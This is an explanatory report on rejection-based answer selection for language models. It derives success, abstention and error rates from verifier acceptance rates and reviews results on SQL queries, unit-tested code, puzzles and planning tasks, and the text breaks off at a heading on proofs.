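# Rejection-based answer selection: returning the first language-model answer that passes a check

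## What does it mean to return the first answer that passes a check?

Rejection-based answer selection is a method for getting more reliable answers from a language model without retraining it. The model proposes an answer, a separate procedure checks it, and the system returns the first answer that passes. A programmer does this by hand when they ask a model for code, run the tests, and ask again if the tests fail. Researchers classify the method as test-time scaling (or inference scaling), which means spending more computation on a question after training.

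In this report, a *candidate* is a proposed answer that has not yet been checked. The *generator* is the language model that proposes it, and the *verifier* is the procedure that accepts or rejects it.

### Why one question has many answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore has a probability distribution over answers, and the correct answer may have some probability without being the most probable one.

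Temperature controls how text is generated from this distribution. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, that a temperature of 0 means always taking the most probable token, while a temperature of 1 means drawing tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Asking again at temperature 0 is therefore pointless in principle, because the verifier would receive the same candidate twice. Different candidates can come from any of three sources.

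Beam search starts with a fixed number k of partial answers, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the k most probable extensions, repeating until the answers are complete. It returns the answers ranked by the model's own probability, which is an imperfect guide to quality. Welleck and colleagues report that in machine translation, wide beams made the output worse by favouring short sentences, and an exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty string. Beam search also requires next-token probabilities, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

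Repeated sampling only requires sending a model the same problem again. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, did this up to 10,000 times per problem at a temperature above zero, so that each candidate was independent of the others. Independent candidates can still be identical. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, repeatedly asked models to name a US state, the answers were concentrated on a few, such as California and Texas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. The same models could describe the right distribution when asked for it, but their answers across separate calls did not follow it.

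The remaining source of candidates is a list that the model writes in reply to a prompt such as "tell 5 jokes about coffee". If each call yields k candidates, then N candidates take about N/k calls. The items are not independent, since the model writes each one with the earlier ones in view. That helps it avoid repeats, but a misreading of the question can also carry through the whole list. On questions with many valid answers, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, got the most varied set by requesting all the answers in one prompt. Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality drops when the list gets too long, so they split it over several calls. Variety is good in itself for jokes, but for a question with one right answer it helps only if at least one of the candidates is correct.

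### The procedure

The system fixes a cap, N, which is the largest number of candidates it will check for one question. It then runs as follows.

1. Propose: the generator produces a candidate, or the system takes the next one from a list it already has.
2. Check: the verifier examines the candidate, without access to the true answer.
3. Accept or reject: if the verifier accepts, the system returns this candidate and stops. If the verifier rejects, the system discards it.
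4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until a candidate passes or the verifier has rejected N of them.
5. Abstain or fall back: if nothing passed, the system returns no answer, which is *abstention*, or hands the question to something else, such as a stronger model or a person.

The cap matters because, without it, the system will keep querying the generator forever if the generator never produces an acceptable answer to a question.

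A small spreadsheet task from Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, shows the loop at work. A user has a column of month names and wants them abbreviated. The user types three examples: January becomes "jan", February becomes "feb" and March becomes "mar". The question for the generator is which program performs this conversion. The verifier runs each proposed program on the three months and compares the results with what the user typed. Suppose the cap is five and the candidates arrive in this order:

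- Candidate 1 puts the whole word in lower case. January comes out as "january", and the verifier rejects it.
- Candidate 2 takes the first three letters. January comes out as "Jan", with a capital, and the verifier rejects it.
- Candidate 3 takes the first three letters and puts them in lower case. All three months match, so the verifier accepts and the system returns this program.

The system never checks a fourth or fifth candidate. The program turns April into "apr" and May into "may" in the rest of the column, as the user wanted.

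But the verifier did not check the rest of the column. If the user had wanted September to become "sept", candidate 3 would have been the wrong program and would still have passed. Devlin and colleagues make the general point that agreeing with the examples is necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient.

### The verifier and its two kinds of error

A verifier can be any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer without access to the true answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) covers hand-written rules, trained classifiers, language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, and symbolic tools that check logic. For selection, how the verifier works matters less than how often it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one.

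| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | True acceptance (rate t) | False rejection (rate 1 − t) |
| Candidate is wrong | False acceptance (rate f) | True rejection (rate 1 − f) |

The September program is a false acceptance. So is code that passes its unit tests (small programs that run the code on chosen inputs) but breaks on an input that no test covers. V and colleagues give an example of false rejection in which a rule fails to recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer.

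A false acceptance ends the search and sends a wrong answer to the user. A false rejection uses up an attempt, but it changes the outcome only if no other correct candidate passes before the cap on attempts. This is why *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes mainly between "oracle" verifiers, such as proof checkers, which never accept a wrong candidate, and imperfect ones, such as unit tests and language models acting as judges, which sometimes do.

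Each rate in the table is a share of its own row. The true acceptance rate t is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The share of returned answers that are wrong depends on these rates and on how many wrong candidates the generator sends to the verifier, so an f of 5% does not mean that 5% of the returned answers are wrong. The next section gives the formula.

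The generator contributes *coverage*, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, whether or not the system chooses it. The single-try accuracy p is the chance that one candidate for a given question is correct. If the candidates are independent, all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. No rule for picking one of the N candidates can have an accuracy higher than the coverage.

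A system can return poor answers even when coverage is very high, meaning that nearly every problem has at least one correct answer among its samples. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection methods they tried, voting and scoring by a trained model, improved at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

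The formula holds for each question separately, but it overstates coverage when applied to an average solve rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this with the same data. The model's average solve rate is 27%, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries if every problem were equally hard. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so ten tries at those add little coverage.

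### When checking is easier than answering

The method makes sense only where the verifier can judge an answer more reliably, or with less computation, than the generator can produce one, which is often the case. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, finding a formal proof may take great ingenuity, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

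Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, described verification as "a simpler task than generation in general". Their experiments lend this some support, since a verifier much smaller than the generator still raised accuracy. However, they suspected that such a verifier relied on coarse cues to tell good solutions from bad ones and did not really check the reasoning, which would make it only a rough filter.

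For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. A complete check of a program needs a precise statement of what the program should do for every input, and Devlin and colleagues observe that such a specification is often harder to write than the program itself. Their verifier therefore used only a few examples, which was more convenient but less strict, as the September case showed.

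### Neighbouring methods

Best-of-N draws N candidates, scores all of them and returns the highest-scoring one, so it cannot stop early. Majority vote draws N candidates and returns the most frequent final answer, without using a verifier. Rejection sampling for training data applies the same accept-or-reject test as rejection-based selection, but it keeps the passing candidates to train a model instead of returning one to a user. Many papers use "verifier" loosely, for a model that only ranks candidates.

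The word "rejection" comes from rejection sampling, a statistical method that draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards some draws so that the rest follow the desired distribution. Welleck and colleagues give the example of drawing strings from a language model and discarding any that are not valid JSON, a common data format. The remaining strings follow the model's own distribution restricted to valid JSON. The same reasoning applies when a pass-or-fail verifier checks independent candidate answers, so the first accepted candidate is a random draw from all the answers that the generator might give and the verifier would accept. The check does not rank the answers that pass, so one that barely passes is as eligible as an excellent one.

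### Early history

*RobustFill* is an early and unusually clear case of the method with a neural generator. The network of Devlin and colleagues wrote short programs for transforming text, and beam search supplied its k best candidates. The system executed these one by one and returned the highest-ranked program that agreed with all the user's examples, typically four. The test set was 205 real spreadsheet tasks, and a task counted as solved only if the program also got six further, unseen examples exactly right. The best version, with a beam of 1,000, solved 92%, against 34% for the previous best neural system. (It also ran unfinished programs during the search and dropped any whose output already contradicted an example.)

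A comparison in the same paper shows how much the check contributed. The researchers trained a second network, nearly identical in design, to write the output text directly instead of writing a program. With a beam of one, the two networks did about equally well. With a beam of 100, the program-writing network reached 81%, while the second network stayed at 53%. A larger search didn't help the second network because there was no way to test its candidates.

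School word problems have no examples to run, so four years later Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier instead. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. A solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning therefore counted as correct. At test time the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, so it used best-of-N selection rather than returning the first solution to pass a check. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain the team equated with a thirtyfold increase in model size. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled up to 400, then began to fall. The team attributed the fall to longer searches finding wrong solutions that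 the verifier scored highly.

Trained scorers are now used well beyond word problems. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes verifiers that read the full record of an AI agent's run, including its calls to outside tools, and give it a single score for ranking. Such a score can also be used for rejection-based selection once someone sets a passing threshold.

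## How does a check change the chance that the returned answer is right?

Suppose a generator answers a particular question correctly 30% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and the system checks at most five candidates. The system will return a correct answer 69% of the time, return a wrong one 18% of the time, and abstain the other 13%. A single unchecked answer would be right 30% of the time and wrong 70%.

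In the previous section's notation, this is p = 0.3, t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and N = 5. The only other assumption is that each candidate is drawn independently.

### One candidate

Out of 100 candidates for this question, 30 are correct on average, and the verifier accepts 27 of those. It also accepts 7 of the 70 wrong ones. So 27 of the 34 candidates it accepts are correct.

The same count in symbols starts with a, the chance that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it:

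a = tp = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

The chance that the verifier accepts a candidate at all, right or wrong, is s:

s = tp + f(1 − p) = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34

The precision of acceptance is a/s, which is 79% here. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive this ratio from Bayes' rule and show that it is the accuracy of a system that keeps drawing until a candidate passes. Because the candidates are independent, the precision doesn't depend on how many the verifier has already rejected.

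Precision is easier to reason about as odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct, initially p/(1 − p), by t/f. In the example, t/f is nine, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7. A verifier with t = 0.45 and f = 0.05 would give the same precision because its ratio is also nine, but it would accept candidates half as often and so take twice as many tries.

Precision depends as much on the starting odds as on the verifier. With t and f unchanged, it is 95% on an easier question with p = 0.7 and 32% on a hard one with p = 0.05. A user therefore needs to know more than the verifier's error rates to judge how far to trust an answer that passed.

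### Up to N candidates

For the system to return a correct answer on try k, the verifier has to reject the first k − 1 candidates and then accept a correct one. The chance of that is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. In the example it is 27% for the first try, 18% for the second, 12% for the third, 8% for the fourth and 5% for the fifth. These terms form a geometric series, and adding up the first N of them gives the chance of success:

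success within N tries = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer within N tries, which is 87% in the example. Their product, the chance of returning a right answer, is 69%. The chance of abstention is (1 − s)^N, or 13%, and the chance of returning a wrong answer is the remaining 18%.

Try k happens only if the verifier rejected every earlier answer, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of tries, which is (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s with a cap of N tries and 1/s without a cap.

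| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 30% | 70% | 0% | 1 |
| Cap of 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% | 1 |
| Cap of 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% | 2.6 |
| Cap of 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 2.9 |
| No cap | 79% | 21% | 0% | 2.9 |

With a cap of 1, the system is right slightly less often than with no check, because the check rejects some correct answers and there is no second try. The check also cuts wrong answers from 70% to 7%. Each further try turns some abstentions into answers, 79% of which are right, so raising the cap increases the number of both right and wrong answers. The success rate can never exceed a/s.

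The two formulas also imply that success equals a times the expected number of tries (0.27 × 2.57 = 0.69). Since a cannot exceed p, success is at most p times the expected number of tries. Raising accuracy from 30% to 90% therefore takes at least three tries on average, even with a perfect verifier.

Iyengar proves the success formula for a slightly different system, which draws and checks all N candidates, then picks one at random from those that passed. Iyengar assigns every candidate a random arrival time, so picking at random among the accepted candidates is the same as taking the one that arrived first. The two systems are therefore equally accurate, but the one that stops at the first accepted candidate uses 2.6 tries instead of five.

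There is some direct evidence that this arithmetic holds for real models. Dorner and colleagues tested their predictions on individual questions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using Qwen3 and Llama models as verifiers. The measured accuracy matched the predictions.

### A perfect verifier and a useless one

A perfect verifier has t = 1 and f = 0, so a and s both equal p and precision is 100%. The success formula then reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is coverage, because the system returns a correct answer whenever the generator produces one within the cap. In the example, coverage is 83%, so the imperfect verifier's errors lower the chance of returning a correct answer by 14 percentage points.

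Most of that loss comes from false acceptances. Setting f to 0 with t still at 0.9 raises success from 69% to 79%, while setting t to 1 with f still at 0.1 raises it only to 73%.

At the other extreme, the verifier's verdict is unrelated to correctness, so t = f and precision is exactly p. If the verifier flips a coin, 30% of the returned answers are still correct, but the system needs two tries on average instead of one. With a cap of five tries, there is also a 3% chance that the coin rejects every answer, which lowers the success rate to 29%. A verifier improves on a single unchecked answer only if t is greater than f, and it makes the output worse if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

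### Independence

The derivation assumes that, for a given question, whether one candidate is correct and accepted doesn't affect whether the others are. Separate calls with the same prompt come very close to this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed 500 mathematics problems that a small Llama model had attempted 256 times each in five separate runs. The tendency of attempts at one problem to succeed or fail together measured 0.0007, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that a run gets a problem either always right or always wrong.

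The assumption fails when the generator sees its earlier candidates, as when it writes a list. The candidates are also not interchangeable then, since a model usually puts its best guess first. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) asked models open-ended medical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 49% of the time when it gave one answer. When it gave a ranked list, the list averaged 3.4 items and contained the right answer 68% of the time, at an average position of 1.4.

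### Ranked lists, and when order matters

For a list, each position k needs its own a_k and s_k. The chance of success is the sum over k of a_k times the product of (1 − s_j) over all earlier positions j. Written out, it begins:

success = a₁ + (1 − s₁)a₂ + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)a₃ + …

If every position has the same a and s, this reduces to the formula for independent draws.

*Cascading Bandits* (2015) describes a "cascade model" of web search with the same structure. A user reads the results from the top, clicks the first attractive one and ignores the rest. The chance that the user clicks anything is 1 minus the product of (1 − s_k) over the whole list. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) points out that shuffling the list leaves that chance unchanged. Similarly, changing the order of candidates affects which acceptable one the system reaches first and how many checks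 it makes, but not how often it abstains.

The returned answer is most likely to be right when candidates are checked in descending order of precision, a_i/s_i, where s_i is the chance that candidate i passes and a_i is the chance that it is right and passes. Swapping two neighbouring candidates, i and j, shows why. If no earlier candidate passes, checking i first returns a right answer from the pair with probability a_i + (1 − s_i)a_j, and checking j first does so with probability a_j + (1 − s_j)a_i. The first probability is larger when a_i/s_i is greater than a_j/s_j. With a perfect verifier, every precision is 100%, so order affects only the number of checks.

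When a question has one right answer and the items on the list are all different, at most one item can be correct, so rejecting the first makes the others more likely to be right. The formula still holds exactly if a_k and s_k are the chances for position k *given that the verifier has rejected everything before it*. It gives the wrong result if they are the chances before any checking.

Suppose a list contains three diagnoses with a 50%, 15% and 5% chance of being right, roughly as in Gemini's lists. The verifier is the same as before, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

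- Checked in the listed order, the system returns the right diagnosis 61% of the time and makes 1.8 checks on average.
- Checked in reverse, it returns the right diagnosis 53% of the time and makes 2.5 checks.
- In both cases it abstains 28% of the time.

Once the verifier rejects the first diagnosis, the chance that the second is right rises from 15% to 27%. Leaving the 15% and 5% unadjusted would give a predicted success rate of 54% for the listed order, which is seven points too low.

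### Duplicates

Checking a rejected answer again can change the verdict only if the verifier can give different verdicts on the same answer, as a language model can. A second check then makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

Duplicates are common. Bay and Yearick found that the 256 answers to a typical problem amounted to about 13 distinct ones, by a measure that gives less weight to rare answers. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues prompted the small medical model MedGemma 4B to reason before answering with a list, its lists averaged more than 480 items, many of them repeats.

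Some duplicate answers differ in their text. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) shows a beam-search list of five database queries in which the second differs from the first only by the word "ASC". That word specifies ascending order, which is the default, so a verifier that runs both queries does the same work twice.

The success formula still holds when independent draws produce duplicate answers, because s already includes every repeat. But the system could do better if it avoided repeating rejected answers. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers to a question are correct and 50% are one particular wrong answer, which the verifier has just rejected. Another ordinary draw has a 30% chance of being correct. If the system could rule out the rejected answer, the chance would be 0.3/(1 − 0.5), or 60%.

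*Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models* (Shi, Bieber and Sutton, 2020) describes a way to avoid repeated draws in cases such as drawing programs one at a time until one passes the user's examples. The method stores the generator's choices as a tree and, after each draw, subtracts that answer's probability from every branch leading to it, so later draws cannot repeat it. It needs the generator's token probabilities, and it compares only the sequence of choices, so it would still treat the two database queries as different. A simpler method is to compare each new candidate with the rejected ones and skip the check if it matches one. This saves the check but not the call that produced the candidate.

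### Why averages mislead

All of these formulas apply to a single question. Using the average p for a set of questions gives a different result, usually one that is much too optimistic.

Suppose that on each try the generator has a 60% chance of solving any question in one half of a set and no chance in the other half. The average p is still 0.3, and the verifier and cap are the same as in the running example. The system returns a right answer 92% of the time on the solvable half. On the other half, the verifier accepts a wrong answer within five tries 41% of the time.

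| | All questions at p = 0.3 | Half at 0.6, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69% | 46% |
| Wrong | 18% | 24% |
| No answer | 13% | 30% |
| Average tries | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Both sets are 27% correct on the first try. They diverge afterwards because the solvable questions drop out early, so later tries go mostly to questions that the generator cannot answer. This also makes late acceptances less reliable.

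Calculating coverage from the average p gives too high a figure whenever the questions have unequal p and each gets more than one try. The chance that all N tries fail, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p (its graph curves upwards), so by Jensen's inequality its average over the questions is higher than its value at the average p. Bay and Yearick therefore call the textbook curve an upper bound and not a prediction.

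This is why, in the MATH example from the previous section, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage after ten tries came out at 96% when calculated from its average solve rate of 27%, but at 61% when calculated from its solve rate on each problem. The 44 problems that the model almost never solves account for most of the difference. Even if the model solved all of the other 84 within ten tries, coverage would be only about 66%.

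Bay and Yearick measure unevenness as the variance of the solve rates divided by the largest variance possible with the same average. It is 0 if all the problems are equally hard, and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never. For this model on MATH it is 0.48. They give a coverage formula for solve rates that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With an average of 0.27 and an unevenness of 0.48, the formula gives 59% coverage after ten tries, close to the measured 61%. A stronger model can have less even results. Llama-3-70B-Instruct averages 48% on the same problems, with an unevenness of 0.61.

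The gap persists with many more samples. If every problem had p = 0.27, 100 samples would leave practically no problems unsolved. In Brown and colleagues' results, 17% of the problems were still unsolved after 100 samples, and each further halving of that share took about four times as many samples.

This slow decline is approximately a power law, with the unsolved share after k tries proportional to k^(−α) for some constant α. But on any single question with p above zero, the chance of still having no correct answer shrinks by the same factor with every try. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that both patterns can hold only if enough of the questions have solve rates close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explicitly links the distribution of these hardest questions to the rate of improvement for the whole set: if the density of questions near p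 = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−α).

An extra try helps much more on some questions than on others. Bae (2026) notes in *Give Up to Get More* that if each try succeeds with probability p, then after k tries, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to a question's coverage. This gain is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). A fifth try adds 8 percentage points at p = 0.2. It adds only 1 point at p = 0.01, because the try will probably fail, and almost nothing at p = 0.9, because an earlier try has almost certainly succeeded.

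Averages of t and f can also mislead. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar compared following the majority of nine verdicts on each candidate with relying on one. Each verdict came from a language-model judge picked at random from a pool of eight. With 64 candidates per question, average acceptance rates predicted a gain of 10.0 percentage points from using the majority, but the actual gain was 4.8. The averages did not reflect how the judges' acceptance rates varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar instead used the rates measured on each question in a separate calibration set, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

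## How much accuracy has been gained on code, proofs and plans?

When a program can check the answers, rejection-based selection has raised accuracy by between less than one and about 40 percentage points. The gain depends largely on what the check establishes. The weakest check below shows only that a database query runs, while the strongest shows that a theorem follows from its axioms. Most of the measurements date from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence about the checks than about current models.

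### Database queries that run

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and the simplest test of an SQL query is to run it. Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues added this test to four models that translate English questions into SQL in *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (2018). Their method rejects a query that isn't valid SQL, causes an error (for instance, by adding up a column of names) or returns nothing. The last rule assumes that every question has an answer in the database.

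For the question "How long did Joyce Jacobs portray her character?", the model's first query searched the character column for Joyce Jacobs and found nothing. With the check, the system discarded that query and correctly searched the actor column instead.

For two of the models, the system generated a full list of candidate queries by beam search and returned the most probable one that ran without an error, which is rejection-based selection on a ranked list. For the other two, it also ran unfinished queries and replaced the parts that failed, so queries that began with an error did not take up places on the list.

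| Model | Questions | When the check ran | Candidates | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-SQL | WikiSQL | During writing | 5 | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| Coarse2Fine | WikiSQL | During writing | 5 | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Template-based | ATIS | At the end | 10 | 32.6% | 37.6% |
| Template-based | GeoQuery | At the end | 10 | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| Sequence-to-sequence | ATIS | At the end | 10 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
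| Sequence-to-sequence | GeoQuery | At the end | 10 | 72.5% | 75.0% |

WikiSQL has simple questions about single Wikipedia tables. ATIS (flights) and GeoQuery (geography) need queries that combine several tables.

A query can run without error and still be wrong, for example because it filters by the wrong year. Without the check, 78.4% of Coarse2Fine's queries were right, 10.7% caused execution errors, and about 11% ran but were wrong. The check could therefore detect only about half of the wrong queries. Once the system had five candidates to choose from, execution errors fell almost to zero, but accuracy rose by only 5.4 points. The system replaced about half of the failed queries with right ones and the rest with queries that ran but were wrong.

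Accuracy rose anyway because the check almost never rejects a right answer. In the notation of the previous section, t is close to 1 and f is about 0.5, so passing the check doubles the odds that a query is right.

The check did less for the sequence-to-sequence model on ATIS, reducing its errors only from 10.5% to 6.3%, so in 60% of the cases where the first query failed, the other nine failed too. Wang and colleagues suspected that the gain was small because the check ran only at the end. That can't be the whole explanation, since the template-based model gained five points on the same questions with a check at the end.

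The same weak check also improved results from a later and much more general model. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) sampled programs from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On Spider, a harder set of database questions, a single sample was right 48.5% of the time. The paper's own selection method, which favours programs whose output agrees with that of other samples, reached 63.6% with 25 samples. Taking the most probable query that ran did better still, though some of that gain comes from ranking the queries by probability.

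### Code that passes its tests

Unit tests can also reject a program that runs but gives a wrong answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make up to 250 independent attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. Each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing the code, checked by the project's unit tests. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts, at least one passed the tests on 56% of the issues. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

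A few extra attempts could make up for a weaker model. In the same software framework, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues, while single attempts with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 24.0% and 26.7%.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues thought had seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 samples.

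All these figures are coverage, and the team estimated them without rerunning the experiment for each number of attempts. Suppose that C of N samples for a problem are correct. The chance that k samples picked from them at random include a correct one is

coverage at k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − C wrong samples) / (ways to choose k from all N samples)

If 3 of 10 samples for a problem are correct, two samples picked at random are both wrong with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%, so coverage at k = 2 is 53%. The benchmark figure, which programmers call pass@k, is the average coverage over all the problems.

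Coverage equals accuracy only with a perfect verifier. The verifier in the SWE-bench experiment was perfect by construction, because the same tests selected the winning attempt and graded it. A developer who wants a model to fix a new bug rarely has tests that already cover the fix, and would have to choose among the 250 attempts with weaker tests. The benchmark's tests were also unreliable on 11.3% of the issues, where they could give different results for the same code.

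*Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (Lavon, Katz and Wolf, 2025) applies execution checks to a more recent model, DeepSeek-V3. As the model writes a program, the system runs several possible next lines on the test cases and gives the model the results. It repeats this under different settings and returns the first program that passes. Accuracy was 96.6% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 73.0% on MBPP-ET, the same benchmark with more extensive tests. The first figure measures how well the system satisfies the tests it was given, and the second is closer to how often the code is right. Neither isolates the effect of retrying, because the model also used the test results as it wrote.

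### How much a weaker test costs

In a November 2026 experiment, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (*Test-Time Self-Play*) varied the strength of the tests while holding the model and problems fixed. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming contest questions. They kept the 28 problems that the model solved at least once in 512 tries but less than 70% of the time.

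The comparison covered seven verifiers. One accepted every program, and three rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, respectively. The other three used the benchmark's public tests (about three per problem), its private tests (about 38 per problem), or both sets. A program counted as correct if it passed both sets.

To build the three intermediate verifiers, the team sorted the 512 programs for each problem into right and wrong, then looked for tests that rejected the intended share of the wrong ones. They used a model-written test only if all the correct programs gave the same output on it. This kept false rejections rare, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of false acceptances. An average of 1.5 tests per problem was enough to reject about 75% of the wrong programs, but the team picked those tests knowing which programs were wrong, which a developer would not know.

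For each problem, the model wrote eight programs and the verifier discarded some. The score was the share of the remaining programs that were correct, or zero if none remained. The equivalence that Iyengar proved implies that this score equals, on average, the accuracy of returning the first accepted program when at most eight are tried.

Yoshiyama and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the verifier weakened, and drawing more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong. The success formula from the previous section explains why. The table applies the formula to the solve rates they measured for the 28 problems, assuming the verifier accepts every correct program.

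| Wrong programs rejected | Calculated accuracy, cap of 8 | Calculated accuracy, cap of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| 25% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 37% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 47% |
| All | 66% | 87% |

With any of the imperfect verifiers, the system nearly always accepts a program within eight tries, so it would rarely use the other 56 allowed by a cap of 64. Only the perfect verifier keeps rejecting programs until a rare correct one appears. At that cap, raising the share of wrong programs rejected from 75% to 100% adds 40 points to accuracy, twice as much as going from no check to 75%.

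The experiment was designed mainly to test an alternative in which the model writes practice problems related to the target problem and trains on them before answering. On average, this beat rejection-based selection at every verifier strength, but it used far more computation, with 19,200 practice attempts per target problem (50 training steps of 384 attempts each) compared with eight programs for selection. On the nine hardest problems, it improved results very little, and it did slightly worse than selection with the strongest verifiers.

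### Puzzles and plans

Some tasks have rules so simple that a short program can check an answer completely. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used such tasks to compare an exact checker with a model that checks its own answers. The model was GPT-4, and each of the four tasks had 100 problems:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The checker evaluates the expression.
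- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, using as few colours as possible. The checker looks at both ends of every connection.
- **Blocksworld:** find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. The checker, an established planning tool called VAL, follows the moves one at a time.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** the same problem with the names of the objects and actions disguised.

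In the self-checking version, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged and criticized it in a separate query. If GPT-4 judged the answer wrong, the next prompt included the criticism and all earlier attempts. With the exact checker, the simplest version resent the original question after each rejection, with no feedback. In another version, GPT-4 was also given the first error the checker found.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
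|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Majority vote of 15 | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| Exact checker, up to 15 tries | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Exact checker, up to 25 tries | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Exact checker with first error reported | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |

Repeating the same question and checking each answer with an exact checker is the simplest form of rejection-based selection, and it beat a single answer on every task. As with the MATH problems in the previous section, the gains are smaller than the average solve rate suggests. A single try solved 16% of the graphs on average, so 15 tries would have solved 93% if every graph were equally hard, but they solved 40%.

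Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's error rates as a verifier. In graph colouring, it accepted 4% of correct answers and 6.5% of wrong ones, which is worse than accepting answers at random, and accuracy fell from 16% to 2%. In Mystery Blocksworld, it accepted only 3 of 103 correct plans, so the loop kept discarding correct plans until it ran out of tries.

The Game of 24 result is harder to explain by error rates alone. GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct expressions and 10% of wrong ones, which should improve accuracy if the candidates are independent. But accuracy fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of two puzzles that could be chance. The candidates were not independent because each new prompt contained GPT-4's criticism of earlier candidates, much of it mistaken. The experiment therefore tested self-criticism as a whole, and a self-check used only to accept or reject answers might have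 done better.

The team concluded that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and an exact checker, and that feedback added little. That fits the results on three of the four tasks. In Blocksworld, however, accuracy was 87% when the first error was reported and 68% with the same number of tries but no feedback. An error such as "this block is not clear to move" may be easier to act on than a message that an expression equals 12.

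GPT-4's error rates do not show how well a 2026 reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, would judge a plan. The exact checkers would work just as well with a newer model, since they do not depend on which model wrote the answer. But a newer model would get more problems right on the first try, so any checker would have less room to improve accuracy.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

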